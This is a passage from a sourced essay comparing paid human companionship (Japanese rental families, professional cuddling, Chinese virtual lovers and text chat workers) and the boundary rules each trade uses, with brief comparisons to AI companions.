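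The best argument for such an arrangement is that it stops the bullying. But a hired man could come to sports day with the girl's knowledge and fool only her classmates. Ichinokawa, who has gone to school events as a friendly uncle with a single mother and her child, may have worked this way. The girl has to be deceived only if the aim is to make her believe she has a father. An adult who opens a companion app knows, as the widow did, that no relative is there, even if hidden human workers write the replies on some services, but a small child might not know this if her mother set up an AI companion as her absent father.

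People who never learn of a deception can't complain about it, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that they weren't harmed. Family Romance advertises "Zero detection reported to date", but even if that is true, it means only that no one has told the company about being caught.

### How the best-known evidence failed

On 19 November 2018 the international channel of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, showed "Happier Than Real", a half-hour documentary about Family Romance. It followed a man who had lost his wife and rented a new wife, a son and a daughter from the firm. According to The Tokyo Reporter's *NHK apologizes over misleading 'rental family' documentary*, the man also worked for Family Romance. NHK apologised in May 2019 and said it hadn't noticed a problem with the casting. The firm told a newspaper that it had asked a member of staff to play the customer, but The Japan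 Times reported that three people NHK had presented as customers turned out to be staff.

On 31 March 2020 the Japanese broadcasters' ethics body, the Broadcasting Ethics and Program Improvement Organization (BPO), issued an opinion on the programme, number 34 in its *Committee Decisions*. BPO's *Broadcasting Ethics Committee* explains that the committee responsible examines how a programme was made and whether the broadcaster kept to its own code. The committee was therefore judging NHK's conduct, and its job did not include finding out how many real clients Family Romance had.

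By then Family Romance was famous well beyond Japan, thanks largely to "A Theory of Relativity", Elif Batuman's April 2018 article in *The New Yorker*, which won a National Magazine Award. Ryu Spaeth retells it in *The New Republic*. Kazushige Nishida, a widower in his sixties whose daughter had broken off contact, rented a wife and daughter to eat dinner and watch television with him. The rented daughter eventually helped him make up with his real one. Reiko Shimada, a single mother, had rented a father called Inaba for her daughter, who had believed for nine years that he was her father and was much happier for it. Inaba, who turned out to be Ishii, walked in while Batuman was interviewing Reiko in a tearoom.

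After the NHK affair, *The New Yorker* investigated its own article and in December 2020 added an editor's note, which The American Conservative's *Japan in the Western Imagination* quotes at length. The editors had found strong evidence that Nishida and Shimada had given false names and that both were married. Shimada was apparently married to Ishii, who had told Batuman he was single. Ishii denied any deception and said the two were real clients. He said he had been supporting Shimada and her family, but did not clearly answer whether he was her husband. Nishida and Shimada admitted changing their names, which they said was for privacy, and insisted that the rest was true.

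Some reports of the correction also contained errors. In *One of the New Yorker's National Magazine Awards could be rescinded*, Caplan wrote that the widower and his rented wife were married to each other, which confuses two separate stories. Spaeth described the couple correctly but left out the editors' qualifier "apparently".

Batuman's article had provided the best-known evidence that a rented relative can lead a lonely man back to his real family and that a child can thrive with a father who is secretly an actor. Little evidence for either claim remains. If Shimada is Ishii's wife, the "rented" father may have been part of the girl's household all along. The stories may still be partly true, as the three of them maintain, but nobody can now tell which parts are true.

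Other writers had already repeated the stories. InsideHook retold Nishida's as fact, and an essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, used it to discuss what money should be able to buy. Ishii's 2017 account of the bullied 12-year-old isn't independent support either, because it comes from the same man and closely resembles Shimada's story. Roc Morin, who interviewed him then, later produced *Family Romance, LLC*, Werner Herzog's 2019 film in which Ishii plays a man who pretends to be a girl's father. Spaeth notes that almost all recent articles on rental families cite Ishii's firm. He also quotes Hiroko Tabuchi of *The New York Times*, who thought it unclear whether the firm rented out families "on any significant scale".

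Many careful people believed the rental-family stories, probably more because reporters tend to meet a company's customers through the company than because of the appetite for stories about weird, lonely Japan that Spaeth blames. In December 2019, NHK had to apologise for another supposed customer, a man who praised a hotel's shoe rental service but worked for Mizuno, the firm that supplied the shoes. The programme's makers had asked the hotel to introduce them to customers, and a Mizuno representative had told the man to pose as one. Alexy's *The Stakes of Intimacy in Contemporary Japan* gives an earlier example of the habit Spaeth describes, a 2009 newspaper story that drew conclusions about the whole country from a man in love with a pillow. But NHK is Japanese, and it was fooled by the rental-family stories too.

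Takeyama ran a similar risk when she met customers through their hosts, but the risk is greater with a rental family agency, because a coached actor would give the same interview as a real client. VICE's reporter sat in on a first meeting between Ruri, a rented friend, and Nonna, who worked in a hostess bar and hid it from her friends and family. It is a little odd that Nonna chose to discuss her secret in front of a journalist, and more noticeable after the NHK affair, but there is no evidence that she was anything other than a client.

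*The New Yorker* defended its article partly by saying that rental relatives are "well documented". There is good evidence that agencies exist and that people pay them. The *Los Angeles Times* reporter saw the training, and Colin hired friends himself, though they presumably knew he was a writer and behaved accordingly. But there is hardly any evidence of how the service affects clients over months or years, and none of Colin, VICE and the Associated Press quotes a parent, guest or child who later learned that someone had been hired.

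Family Romance still lists NHK first among the media that come to it for its "authentic human relationships". On the same page, Ishii says the idea of renting a family member did not exist in Japan when he founded the firm in 2009, but the *Los Angeles Times* had described Oiwa's waiting list seventeen years earlier.

### What academics have studied instead

Brief searches in English and Japanese, and in the medical database PubMed, found no peer-reviewed fieldwork on rented relatives or friends. A longer search of Japanese journals might find some. The University of Pittsburgh's *Commodifying Intimacy* also includes no studies of rental families in its list of anthropologists' work on paid intimacy in Japan, though it lists studies of hostess clubs, host clubs and maid cafés, where waitresses in costume entertain the customers.

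The existing academic work approaches the subject indirectly. *Bisnis Persewaan Keluarga dalam Naskah Drama Televisi Kazoku Kashimasu* (Pradityasari and Amalijah, 2016) examines the business through the script of a television drama. Wedayanti's *Korelasi Haji Bunka dengan Kebutuhan Jasa Penyewaan Kekasih dan Anggota Keluarga* connects the demand for rented lovers and relatives with Japan's culture of shame. Allison's extensive fieldwork among people who have no family to rely on helps explain why anyone would want a stand-in, but not what happens once the stand-in arrives.

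Rental families are hard to study partly for practical reasons. Researchers can observe a host club night after night, but a rented mother works in somebody's home or at a wedding, where an observer taking notes would reveal that she was hired. Researchers could look for clients through a general population survey instead of relying on people the agencies choose, but the service is so rare that they would have to question a great many people to find a few.

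### The rules agencies say they follow

According to Tokyo Weekender, no Japanese law deals specifically with rented relatives, and the arrangements count as ordinary personnel contracts. So each agency sets its own boundary rules, and outsiders know them mainly from what agencies and their workers tell reporters.

Miyabi told Colin that Client Partners had two rules, no romance and no lending money. These rules are nearly the opposite of how Fantasy worked, as you would expect from a business that sells by the hour. Aki said she and her colleagues meet clients in public places and "in principle" don't go to their homes. The agency says it refers people with depression to a doctor or therapist.

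The workers' own stories suggest some flexibility. Miyabi's clients include widowers who want someone to watch television with, which probably means meeting at home rather than in a café. Aki says that one of her regulars, an executive named Hokuto, became depressed after his forced retirement and was drunk and aggressive towards restaurant staff when they first met. She kept seeing him, and says that he drank less the more often they met. She may also have told him to see a doctor, but the VICE article doesn't mention it.

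The agencies disagree about how long a role should last. Ichinokawa says that a Heart Project worker plays a role only once, because doing it again is asking for failure, while Family Romance will supply the same father for a whole childhood. Ichinokawa's limit would prevent the worst of the long deceptions, but his reason for it is purely practical. He seems to mean that the worker would get caught. His workers already have to memorise names and invent childhood memories, and he has hidden in the toilet when he ran out of answers. Each further visit would give the family more to compare with the last one.

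Ending a job is simple when no one has been deceived. Ruri shrugged when VICE's reporter asked whether she would see Nonna again. Hayato, whose parents believed his false engagement was real, had to invent a breakup. He told them that Miyabi loved her career more than she loved him and had transferred to another branch, and he pretended to be heartbroken. The story spared him from confessing, but it left his parents believing they had lost a future daughter-in-law.

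Maki Abe, the head of Client Partners, told Colin that the company's ultimate aim was to make itself unnecessary. Aki likewise says that all she can do for clients is teach them how to make friends. One client, a bullied boy, had shut himself in his room for weeks before his mother called the agency. Aki got him talking about manga and eventually persuaded him to go outside. When she spoke to VICE, she was still meeting him every two weeks.

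## Professional cuddling: written contracts and interviews with practitioners

Cuddling businesses publish their rules, whereas rental family agencies mostly describe theirs to reporters. Many cuddling practitioners also have every client sign a copy of the rules, so outsiders can read what the two sides agreed to, but it is harder to find out whether they follow the rules during a session.

The main academic study of the trade is *Decoupling touch from sex*, which Paulo Santos published in *Frontiers in Sociology* in 2023. He worked on it from 2017 to 2020, first in Italy and then in Portugal. He did his fieldwork online, partly because neither country had any professional cuddlers at the time and partly because sessions are expensive. He analysed 46 newspaper articles, 16 forum discussions and 25 websites, and interviewed ten practitioners aged 25 to 55. Four worked in Germany, three in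 Britain, two in the Netherlands and one in Switzerland. He tried many times to recruit men but found only one.

Santos mainly wanted to know why people confuse cuddling with sex work and how practitioners cope with the stigma. He picked interviewees who knew the trade well, and at least two of them ran agencies. They could explain the rules well, but they also needed the trade to look respectable. Santos attended no sessions and interviewed no clients, so he had little to check their accounts against.

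### What the contract settles

Santos quotes four clauses from the contract of a social network for cuddlers, where members can start offering paid sessions after little more than registering. He explains the need for a contract with "double contingency", a term from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Each of two people has to guess what the other expects before deciding how to act, and each knows that the other is guessing too. Strangers can usually rely on custom, but it helps them little with spooning, because most people have only done that with a lover. Hugo, the one man Santos interviewed, said his friends thought of cuddling as foreplay.

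Clause 3 forbids the cuddler to offer sexual or fetish services, so a client who suspects that "cuddling" is a euphemism knows that these are not for sale. Clause 15 forbids both sexual activity and soliciting for sex. The ban on soliciting makes asking a breach in itself, which addresses clients who might otherwise see no harm in asking because the cuddler can always say no.

Clause 16 requires both people to stay clothed in more than underwear and to change out of each other's sight. In VICE's *Stop Trying to Have Sex with Your Professional Cuddler*, Rachel Cassandra describes working for an agency called Cuddle Time. The rules she recited to her first client were no nudity, no kissing and no sexual touch. He wore boxer shorts, which broke none of those rules, and she stripped down to a sports bra and shorts. She later learned that cuddlers didn't have to undress, although clients often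 asked them to. Clause 16 would have settled what to wear before they met.

Clause 17 bans kissing and any touching of areas that underwear covers. Both people know where those areas are, so a client can't claim he misjudged. Kissing needs its own mention because many people kiss their friends and relatives, and a client could honestly believe a kiss was platonic.

The rules on clothing and hands work well because both people can see when someone breaks them. The word "platonic" leaves far more to interpretation. Santos quotes the code of another business, an agency that forbids client and practitioner to "pursue or encourage sexual arousal". That rule depends on what they intend, but the code also specifies a tank top and shorts that cover the top half of the thigh.

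None of the clauses Santos quotes limits what either person may say about their feelings or how many sessions a client may buy. A practitioner could tell every client that fate had brought them together, as the host Yoshi told his customers, without breaching these clauses.

Some rules protect the website more than the people in a session. The network forbids profile photos that are suggestive "even to a mild degree". It bans members who offer or solicit sex, partly to keep the community's image separate from illegal activity.

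### A session from screening to goodbye

Screening starts before the practitioner and client meet. Cuddlist, an American company that trains practitioners and lists them on its website, has new clients answer questions online about what they hope to gain. The practitioner then contacts them to "get the vibe", as one told a reporter. Lydia, one of Santos's interviewees in England, holds a video call in which she asks clients why they booked and what they expect, and makes sure they are comfortable with the session being platonic. Rita, who also works in England, explains the rules again when the client arrives and then asks for a signature, "just to double check that they're aware".

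The repetition is probably tedious for a well-behaved client. But a client who breaks a rule after hearing it three times can't plausibly claim he didn't know it, and the practitioner doesn't have to introduce a new rule when she is already uncomfortable.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *One-on-one ‘cuddlists’ hug and spoon clients* gives the fullest description of a session. Ivy Dremon, a 24-year-old practitioner, gave her client Rashida green tea and recited the code of conduct. Then she added two limits of her own, asking Rashida not to touch her feet or put too much pressure on her jaw. No standard contract would include these limits, because they are specific to Dremon's body. Stating them first also shows the client how to state a limit, which Cuddlist's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as part of the job.

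Cuddlist also requires every session, "without exception", to begin with an opening agreement. *Your First Cuddle Session*, one practitioner's guide for new clients, has a version where both people promise to move if they become uncomfortable and to speak up if they notice they are "TOLERATING" something. This requires more than a lack of objections. Many people will put up with an awkward hug out of politeness, and a client may be as likely to do so as the practitioner.

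Dremon then asked, "Would you like my arm around your shoulder?" and Rashida said yes. Before they moved to the floor, where Rashida would lean back against her, Dremon asked, "Ever heard of the toboggan?" Dremon asked permission the first time, but her second question was closer to a suggestion, so consent may be less formal in practice than in the training material. The principle is still that agreeing to an arm around the shoulder doesn't commit the client to anything else.

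Sexual arousal doesn't by itself break the rules. The agency whose code Santos quotes tells clients that arousal is "a healthy human response to all kinds of things including touch". Client and practitioner may mention it or let it pass, as long as neither tries to increase it. If a man could be thrown out for an erection, which he can't control, he would probably spend the session worrying about getting one. Santos also sees the rule as a chance for men to feel desire, admit it and choose not to act on it.

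At the end, Dremon told Rashida that she was probably feeling high and might also have strong emotions. Dremon attributed the high to oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding. Whether or not this is correct, the explanation discourages a client from concluding that she has met someone extraordinary.

This session was unusually easy, though. Most clients are men, but Rashida was a woman and a family therapist, and both women knew they would be in the newspaper.

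### When clients ignore the rules

In The Pitch's *Snuggle Sesh*, Cuddlist chief executive Keeley Shoup says the practitioner first redirects the client's hands, then explains what was wrong if that fails, and then decides whether to end the session. Kristi Lippincott, who works in Austin, is stricter. If a client breaks a rule, she ends the session immediately and gives no refund, according to Reporting Texas' *Austin Professional Cuddler Aims to Heal Through Touch* (2021). The refund policy matters because it lets her stop a session without losing the fee.

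Cassandra took her job at Cuddle Time because she was desperate for money. Her client had agreed to the rules, but he pressed himself against her, brushed her face with his lips and touched her breasts. She pushed him away and repeatedly said, "I just want to remind you of our agreements." She could appeal to the agreement, but he ignored it.

Practitioners disagree about how common this is. Shoup says it doesn't happen often. Travis Sigley, who started in San Francisco and whom VICE calls the country's first practitioner, says nobody crossed a line in eight years. But Casey Nin, who worked for Cuddle Time, said clients did so "most of the time". A former cuddler in Civil Beat's *Snuggle Up Professional Cuddling Is Going Mainstream* (2018) also said clients frequently tried to go further than cuddling.

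Shoup has a company to promote, so her estimate may be low, but all four could be right about their own clients. Sigley is a man, and he discusses his methods with each new client over tea. Cuddle Time's home page showed two young women with a lot of cleavage, and the agency embellished its workers' profiles with words like "submissive". It told clients to think of a session as "like making out with your girlfriend", except that she wasn't their girlfriend and making out was forbidden. The agency attracted customers by hinting at sexual contact that its rules forbade, and left the cuddler to disappoint them in person. In its job contract, it said that it screened clients but wasn't legally responsible for anything that happened in a session. Nin chose a photo of herself in a turtleneck, but doubted that she could earn as much without "that hook of a potentially sexual service".

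A boundary rule is therefore weak evidence of what a business wants its customers to believe. It helps to read the advertising as well.

### Why many practitioners refuse to be companions

Clients often want more than cuddling. Some practitioners will watch a film, cook a meal or walk hand in hand in the park with them, and The Pitch mentions some who offer to travel with clients for a weekend. Many practitioners in Santos's study turn such requests down. They told him this work blurs the line between their jobs and their private lives, and they worry it will lead to romantic feelings.

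These practitioners avoid the confusion between service and romance that Takeyama's hosts deliberately created by taking customers out after closing time. A cuddling session has a booked hour, a contract and often a studio, which remind the client that the closeness is a service. None of these is present in the park, where two people holding hands look like a couple to everyone, perhaps including the client.

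The worry about feelings seems justified. In *When Clients Develop Feelings for their Practitioner*, Siemon describes a client who became attached to her, accused her of being in it only for the money and hung up on her. She says deep feelings are common among clients, and more likely in cuddling than in other caring work. Nin's clients asked her on dates. She said that people without much intimacy in their lives feel they have found something extraordinary when they can open up to someone. Money was her main motive, but she also said "when I'm there, I'm all theirs", which is close to a definition of bounded authenticity.

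Not every practitioner keeps to the limits. Quartz reports that one collected a client from a bar at two in the morning and took him home without charging. This was kind and quite possibly right, but he might reasonably have wondered afterwards whether their relationship was still only professional.

Cuddlist bars practitioners who also do other work, such as massage, from offering a first-time cuddling client any other service. After that session, the two can discuss a change, and Cuddlist recommends that they sign a waiver. It makes sense to delay the sales pitch, because a client who has just been held for an hour is in a poor position to judge it.

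### Training, certification and public suspicion

Cuddlist charged $799 for its May 2026 certification course, about the price of ten hours of sessions at its minimum rate of $80 an hour. The course lasts two weeks, with one to three hours of work a day and compulsory live classes on Zoom. Trainees take quizzes on the code of conduct, consent, screening, trauma and how to respond when a client breaks a rule. To appear on the website, they also need the lead trainer's approval, a background check and a $39.99 monthly membership. Members can join supervision calls about difficult clients and ethical problems. They may refuse any individual client, though not on grounds such as race, age or sexual orientation.

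Cuddlist doesn't employ its practitioners, who keep their session fees. Its income depends on how many people train and stay listed, so unlike a host club, it earns nothing extra directly when an infatuated client books every day. But it has a reason to make cuddling sound like a promising career, and it advertises its course as teaching sessions "that keep your clients coming back".

Nobody has to take a course like this. Santos's social network asked applicants for a photo and required them to be reliable, be "affectionate to anyone" and accept its contract. The second requirement is strange in a trade that emphasizes the right to refuse. MEL Magazine contrasts one trainer's 40-hour course with The Snuggle Buddies, a large cuddling website whose only training was a book of poses. In Civil Beat, a member of the trade called it "the wild, wild west" and wanted practitioners to have some form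 of licence or accreditation. The psychologist Rudy Nydegger pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer that without licences, clients can't easily tell who is legitimate.

Practitioners want recognition partly because of how people treat them. A Philadelphia cuddler's mother told him that his work sounded like prostitution, and Hugo said most of his old friends didn't understand why he cuddled professionally. Naomi de Szegheo-Lang, in a 2015 article that Santos discusses, used the hostility towards cuddling to study how societies decide which kinds of closeness are normal. She returned to the subject in her dissertation, *Queer Feeling* (2018). She thought that journalists were careful to distance cuddlers from sex workers. Santos agrees that they draw the distinction but thinks they do so sceptically. His example is a newspaper's remark that the business was taking off "even though the clothes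 stay on", which suggests doubt that the work is really non-sexual.

This suspicion helps explain why the contracts cover sex in much more detail than attachment. Santos thinks that the more practitioners screen men and make them sign promises, the more they confirm the idea that men who want touch are dangerous. He accepts that unwanted advances are a problem, and it is hard to see which of these precautions practitioners could safely drop.

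### Practising refusal at cuddle parties

Researchers have observed people negotiating touch at cuddle parties, where strangers meet to cuddle. Cuddlist's co-founder says individual sessions developed from these parties. For *Touch Me if You Can*, Mayr (2022) took part in parties, interviewed participants and collected diaries. Mayr concludes that the parties are "bounded playgrounds", where people can explore touch with permission because the usual expectations about sex and relationships are weaker.

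Buchter, who also took part in such events, describes opening exercises in which people rehearse the rules by stating limits, expressing desires and coping with rejection. At a party the Daily Hampshire Gazette covered, the facilitator asked the woman beside him whether he could kiss her. She said no, and he answered, "Thank you for taking care of yourself." The exercise gives people a gracious reply to "no", which is useful because many people agree to things mainly to avoid hurting someone.

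A guest at a cuddle party can usually refuse one person and cuddle another, but a practitioner who refuses may lose a regular client. Mayr's and Buchter's findings may therefore not hold for paid sessions. It is also unclear whether a refusal by an AI companion means the same thing as a refusal by a person.

### Where a worker's own limits come from

Research on webcam models, who perform live erotic shows online while talking to viewers, suggests that the limits workers actually keep can change a good deal, even though contracts make limits look fixed. For *The Boundaries of Business and Pleasure*, DeLacey (2024) interviewed 23 models, 22 in the United States and one in Canada, most for about two hours. She sorted the sources of their limits into personal, social and legal.

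Practitioners based their personal limits on morality, taste and experience. Vicky refused to insult clients who asked for it and told them, "I prefer to love you." Taylor used to act out fantasies in which a client exposed himself to a worker at a drive-through restaurant. One night a client really did it, and Taylor heard the young woman shriek. Taylor never did such a scene again and stopped bringing real people into clients' fantasies.

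Other limits loosened with time. Veronica kept her clothes on when she started, and later offered a wide range of shows. Emma would do certain risky role-plays only with regular clients she trusted. Money also loosened limits, but Melanie had a commercial reason to keep hers. She said that if she charged a client a lot for something that made her uncomfortable, her discomfort would spoil the show and he would be more likely to complain.

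The social limits came largely from fear of exposure. Viewers can record a show and post it elsewhere, and models had seen others shamed on social media for performing taboo scenes. The legal limits came from the platforms' terms of service more than from legislation. Those terms are often stricter than American law because the companies that process card payments put pressure on the platforms. Models who disagreed with a rule sometimes worked around it. When a platform banned the word "hypnosis", Taylor renamed the hypnosis shows.

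DeLacey reports that all the models shaped their shows mainly around what they liked, did well and felt comfortable with. Her sample may make the industry look better than it is, because she recruited 20 of the 23 models through social media, none worked for a studio, and people who couldn't maintain their limits under pressure may have left the work. *Managing intimacy* (2026), which draws on interviews with 21 Dutch online sex workers, focuses more on the platforms and argues that they radically blur workers' boundaries.

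Santos's interviewees explained their rules but, at least in the published extracts, said little about when they had bent them. If cuddlers are anything like webcam models, they are most likely to bend rules for regulars, whom they like and whose payments they rely on. Cuddlist requires the opening agreement at every session, which seems sensible because regulars then hear the same terms each time.

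A webcam model can also block a viewer instantly, although he may come back under another name, whereas a cuddler has to get a man off her futon and out the door. Lippincott makes sure a third party knows about her appointments.

### What nobody has measured

No published studies seem to follow professional cuddlers' clients over time. Agencies instead cite research on touch in general, which Santos thinks they do partly to look like health professionals. Some of that research is good. *Therapeutic Touch in the Human Validation Process Model* summarises a meta-analysis by Packheiser and colleagues, which combined 137 studies and found that touch interventions reduced depression, anxiety and pain, with medium-sized effects overall. An hour of cuddling probably makes many people feel better that day, but the meta-analysis doesn't establish what happens to somebody who buys that hour every week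 for two years.

The closest thing to client data is a company figure. Experience Magazine reported that Cuddlist had 15,000 clients after four years, two thirds of them repeat customers. Clients would return if the sessions helped them, but also if they had become emotionally dependent on a practitioner. Nydegger objected that people who have to pay for a hug really need help forming relationships. To test this objection, researchers could randomly assign new clients to start immediately or after six months, and compare their loneliness, spending and contact with other people. They would need to follow regular clients for longer.

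Nobody has observed a representative set of sessions. Researchers could still ask platforms for records of complaints, bans and sessions that ended early, which would show how often practitioners have to enforce the contract.

The evidence so far is anecdotal and comes mostly from practitioners. Megaphone Oz's *The growing popularity of professional cuddling in times of loneliness* describes a client of Jerika, a cuddler in Sydney, who messaged to thank her and tell her he had been on the first date of his life. A client who had given up on dating because he had Jerika would have had less reason to message her.

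## Paid companions who work by text: surveys, interviews and testimony

Some paid companions work entirely by phone and never meet their clients, unlike hosts and cuddlers, who have to be in the room. They are the closest human counterpart to an AI companion, because both give the customer much the same thing, words on a screen and sometimes a voice. They also have no club that closes at 1 a.m. or studio that clients have to leave. These similarities make text work a good test of whether norms for human companions transfer to AI companions. A cuddler's rule about clothing may not suit an AI companion simply because software has no body, but if a texter's rule doesn't suit one, the likely reason is that no person is writing the messages.

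Paid companionship by text has two forms. In China, customers knowingly hire "virtual lovers". Elsewhere, companies pay people to message customers as invented characters, and the customers often believe these characters are real.

### Virtual lovers in China

Chinese shops began selling virtual lovers in 2014, on the e-commerce site Taobao and the forum Baidu Tieba. Sixth Tone's *Understanding the Logic of China's Virtual Love Trade* gives a good overview based on interviews with workers, shop owners and clients, though it doesn't give the number of interviews. Most of the workers were under 25 and did the job part-time alongside a degree or an office job. Most of the clients were in their twenties, and about three-quarters were women. In 2014, a month of messages or calls for an hour or more a day cost up to 450 yuan ($73). By 2018, a top-rated lover could charge 1,999 yuan.

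Customers can choose a character for the companion to play. An "uncle next door" texts the customer in the morning, checks at lunchtime that she has eaten, listens to her complaints about school and says goodnight. Other customers ask for a tyrannical boss or an abusive stepmother.

Tan and Xu did fieldwork with male virtual lovers and found that the men explicitly ruled out sex and meeting in person but otherwise behaved as a boyfriend would. RADII's *From Lovers to Duck Demons, Unusual Virtual Services are Booming* describes the same two rules. An AI companion can't break the rule against meeting in person. Like the cuddlers' contracts, these rules don't limit how much love a worker may declare.

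Workers start expressing affection early. One trainer told Sixth Tone's researchers that he called a new client *qin'ai de* or *baobei*, both roughly "dear", from the first messages. He thought it sounded low-class but said that customers liked it. Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, interviewed 16 users, mostly women, of an AI boyfriend on Soul, a Chinese social and dating app. They found that it declared its love almost at once and used pet names by the first or second exchange. Many of the women found this inauthentic because they expected a relationship to develop gradually. The trainer may have misjudged his customers, but people who have paid for half an hour with a boyfriend have a reason to skip the gradual start that people who meet an AI boyfriend on a dating app may want most of all.

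### What customers say they are buying

*Virtual boyfriends a match for China's single women* (Li and Roxburgh, 2019) quotes Robin, a 19-year-old student who had spent more than 1,000 yuan on virtual boyfriends. She worried that people would think her fussy if she brought them her stress, but not virtual boyfriends, because she was paying and "they have to reassure me". Lisa, a 28-year-old executive in Shanghai, hired men to act out romantic scenes by text. She described feelings of love "in letting myself feel like I was being loved", and said she felt no guilt towards real people because she was only buying a service.

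Both women stayed aware that they were paying for the service, and paying made it more useful to them. Robin could be tiresome, and Lisa could enjoy a romance without betraying anyone. Robin wouldn't have the same reason to pay for an AI companion, because she can't inconvenience it.

In *Virtually girlfriends* (2021), Tan and Shi argue that women hire male virtual lovers to relieve the frustrations of daily life and aren't looking for a partner offline. They connect this with a new confidence among young urban women, who are willing to say what they want and buy it. Some men who hire virtual girlfriends seem to want practice. Sixth Tone's researchers met a student at a top university who barely spoke to his roommates and almost never talked to girls, so he hired a virtual girlfriend to find out what it was like. None of this research shows whether such practice helps anyone later.

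Inquirer's *Virtual lovers in demand, but some fail to impress* quotes Zhao Jialu, a teacher at a university counselling centre, who thought some buyers had no siblings and longed for them, or for attention from friends. A paid romantic partner may not meet those needs well.

### Stock phrases and replies "from the heart"

Shops give their workers lists of possible replies. Tan and Xu report that some shops pay part-time "emotion consultants" or strategists about 800 yuan a month to write phrases for different situations, including polite ways to deflect a client who asks about the lover's private life. The scripts that create intimacy therefore also help workers limit it, because workers can withhold details such as where they live without snubbing the client.

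But the stock phrases please customers less. One male virtual lover said that "Standardized answers aren't as good as those 'from the heart'" (*zouxin*), but that sincere replies soon wore him out. He compared himself to a computer game character whose power takes time to recover. Zhuansun Xu, a 22-year-old currency trader who worked as a virtual boyfriend in the evenings, told Li and Roxburgh how he made himself feel sincere: "While we're interacting, I tell myself: I really am her boyfriend". He stopped thinking that way when the session ended.

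Zhuansun was deep acting, and he apparently had no trouble stopping. But he may be unusual, because he had been doing the job for a year, and Sixth Tone's researchers found that turnover was high and that exhausted or frustrated workers mostly quit.

The trainer said that a lover shouldn't have too many clients at once, because replies would slow down and the experience would suffer. An AI companion doesn't slow down in this way, and its operator doesn't have to choose between easy replies and tiring ones. A warm, personal message costs the company about as much as a bland one of the same length, so the company saves little by making replies less warm or personal.

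### The rules one platform enforced

*The Softcore Pornography and National Censorship on China's Digital Platform* (Zhang, 2023), a master's thesis, examines how virtual lovers came to sell erotic services that their platforms forbade. It draws on interviews with 15 people aged 19 to 25 and concentrates on one shop, "Tree Hollow Y", on the messaging app WeChat. Shops use the phrase "tree hollow", meaning a place to whisper secrets, because sites such as Taobao block searches for "virtual lover".

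The shop had about 200 workers, mostly students or recent graduates. Half an hour of texting with an ordinary worker cost 5 yuan. The platform kept 60%, leaving her 2 yuan, or roughly 30 cents. She also had to meet weekly targets for turnover and number of orders or be dismissed. After China's Covid lockdowns ended, a worker who avoided erotic services was doing well if she made 150 yuan a week. Those who offered them could reportedly make over 10,000 yuan a month, about fifteen times as much.

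A banner on the shop's page promised "green chat" and rejected vulgarity. But the conversations took place on the workers' own WeChat accounts, where managers couldn't see them, and the platform acted only if a customer complained. Managers told workers to retain customers, but one interviewee said "they do not tell us how we can do it". She took this as a request for sexual performances. Customers could cancel within five minutes for a refund, so a woman who refused a customer could lose the order. An interviewee began to offer phone sex after a client told her that she was stupid to earn so little by chatting and that he was saying it for her own good.

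At Tree Hollow Y, a worker could refuse when customers harassed her, but only in the cordial wording that the platform prescribed. This rule mainly protected the customer's feelings. A cuddler, by contrast, can end the session and keep the fee.

The platform did carefully police one rule, its ban on private payments, which let workers avoid its commission. It sent "mystery shoppers", people posing as customers, to catch workers who accepted such payments. It could presumably have had the same shoppers ask for sex. Zhang set out to study erotic services and did so on a cheap platform, so the pressure there may have been unusually strong.

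### A chat worker in Nairobi

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained as an air cargo agent in Nairobi but couldn't find work in aviation. He took a job labelling data for AI systems, and when it didn't cover his bills, he added a second job as a "chat moderator" for New Media Services. He describes that second job in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025), his testimony for a research project in which data workers document their own conditions.

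The advertisement mentioned "interactive and creative communication" with subscribers. In practice he wrote romantic and sexual messages as people the company had made up. His dashboard usually showed three to five personas that he could run at once. On the same day he might be Jessica, a 24-year-old lesbian student from California, and Joe, a 30-year-old gay man from Florida. Several workers shared each persona across shifts, so he often took over a conversation that had been going on for days. He had to read back quickly to learn what the persona had already said, and sometimes whether it was a man or a woman.

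The company paid him $0.05 for each message that met a required character count. Applicants had to type at least 40 words a minute. The dashboard showed a running count of messages, and the company measured response time, user engagement and continuity between shifts. Workers who fell behind risked warnings, fewer assignments or dismissal. A worker paid this way earns less when a conversation ends, even if ending it would be good for the user.

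Asia, a straight man who helped to run church services, had to keep everything true about himself out of the chats and write as whoever the user wanted. He couldn't refuse or skip a conversation, whereas virtual lovers in China tell the shop in advance whether they will take same-sex clients and which services they will provide.

He says the work damaged his sense of who he was. When the platform ran one of its periodic checks for bots and asked him to prove he was human, he panicked, insisted that he was a real woman, and described his periods. This is a stark example of the confusion that worried Hochschild.

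A non-disclosure agreement barred him from explaining any of this at home, and his wife thought he was repairing servers. He told another man that he loved him while his wife and children slept beside him in their single room. He became withdrawn and found it hard to tell his wife that he loved her. The agreement protected the company's secret, but it also kept him from seeking help from the people most likely to notice that he needed it.

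This is essentially one man's testimony. He interviewed seven colleagues, but he chose whom to ask and which quotes to print. One of those he quotes had a partner who left and took their two-year-old son. He is also secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions. All of this matters for any claim about how typical his experience was, but it doesn't make him unreliable about his own daily work.

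The cause of the harm is less certain. According to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for a data-labelling company before starting his chat shift. He developed insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and sexual difficulties. Either job might have caused these problems, and doing both must have been worse than doing either alone.

Independent reporting indicates that the trade operates on a considerable scale. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) and VICE World News signed up undercover with Texting Factory, one of the firms Asia names. They also spoke to chat workers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, the Caribbean, Latvia and Britain, who had worked for nine companies between them. The men and women they interviewed always posed as women. The Bureau's reporters found the business surprisingly sophisticated and regimented.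 Their findings fit Asia's description of targets and dashboards but can't confirm what happened at New Media Services.

### What Asia inferred about AI

Asia suspects that the company used his conversations to train AI companions. He also wonders whether he was impersonating one, so that users who thought they had bought an AI girlfriend were texting a man in Nairobi.

He had several reasons. Users sometimes asked whether he was real or gave him small tests. The platform recorded his messages and tracked how he kept people engaged. Conversations passed so smoothly from one worker to the next that he suspected another system sat between him and the user.

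All of this could happen at a company with no connection to AI companions. A firm that pays by the message has to record messages. Someone who suspects a profile is fake will ask whether it is real, and any shared inbox needs software to pass conversations between workers. Asia never learned what users saw on their screens or what the company did with the chats. His suspicion about training is still reasonable, because thousands of flirtatious conversations would be useful to anyone building an AI companion. A contract or a record of a data transfer could confirm it.

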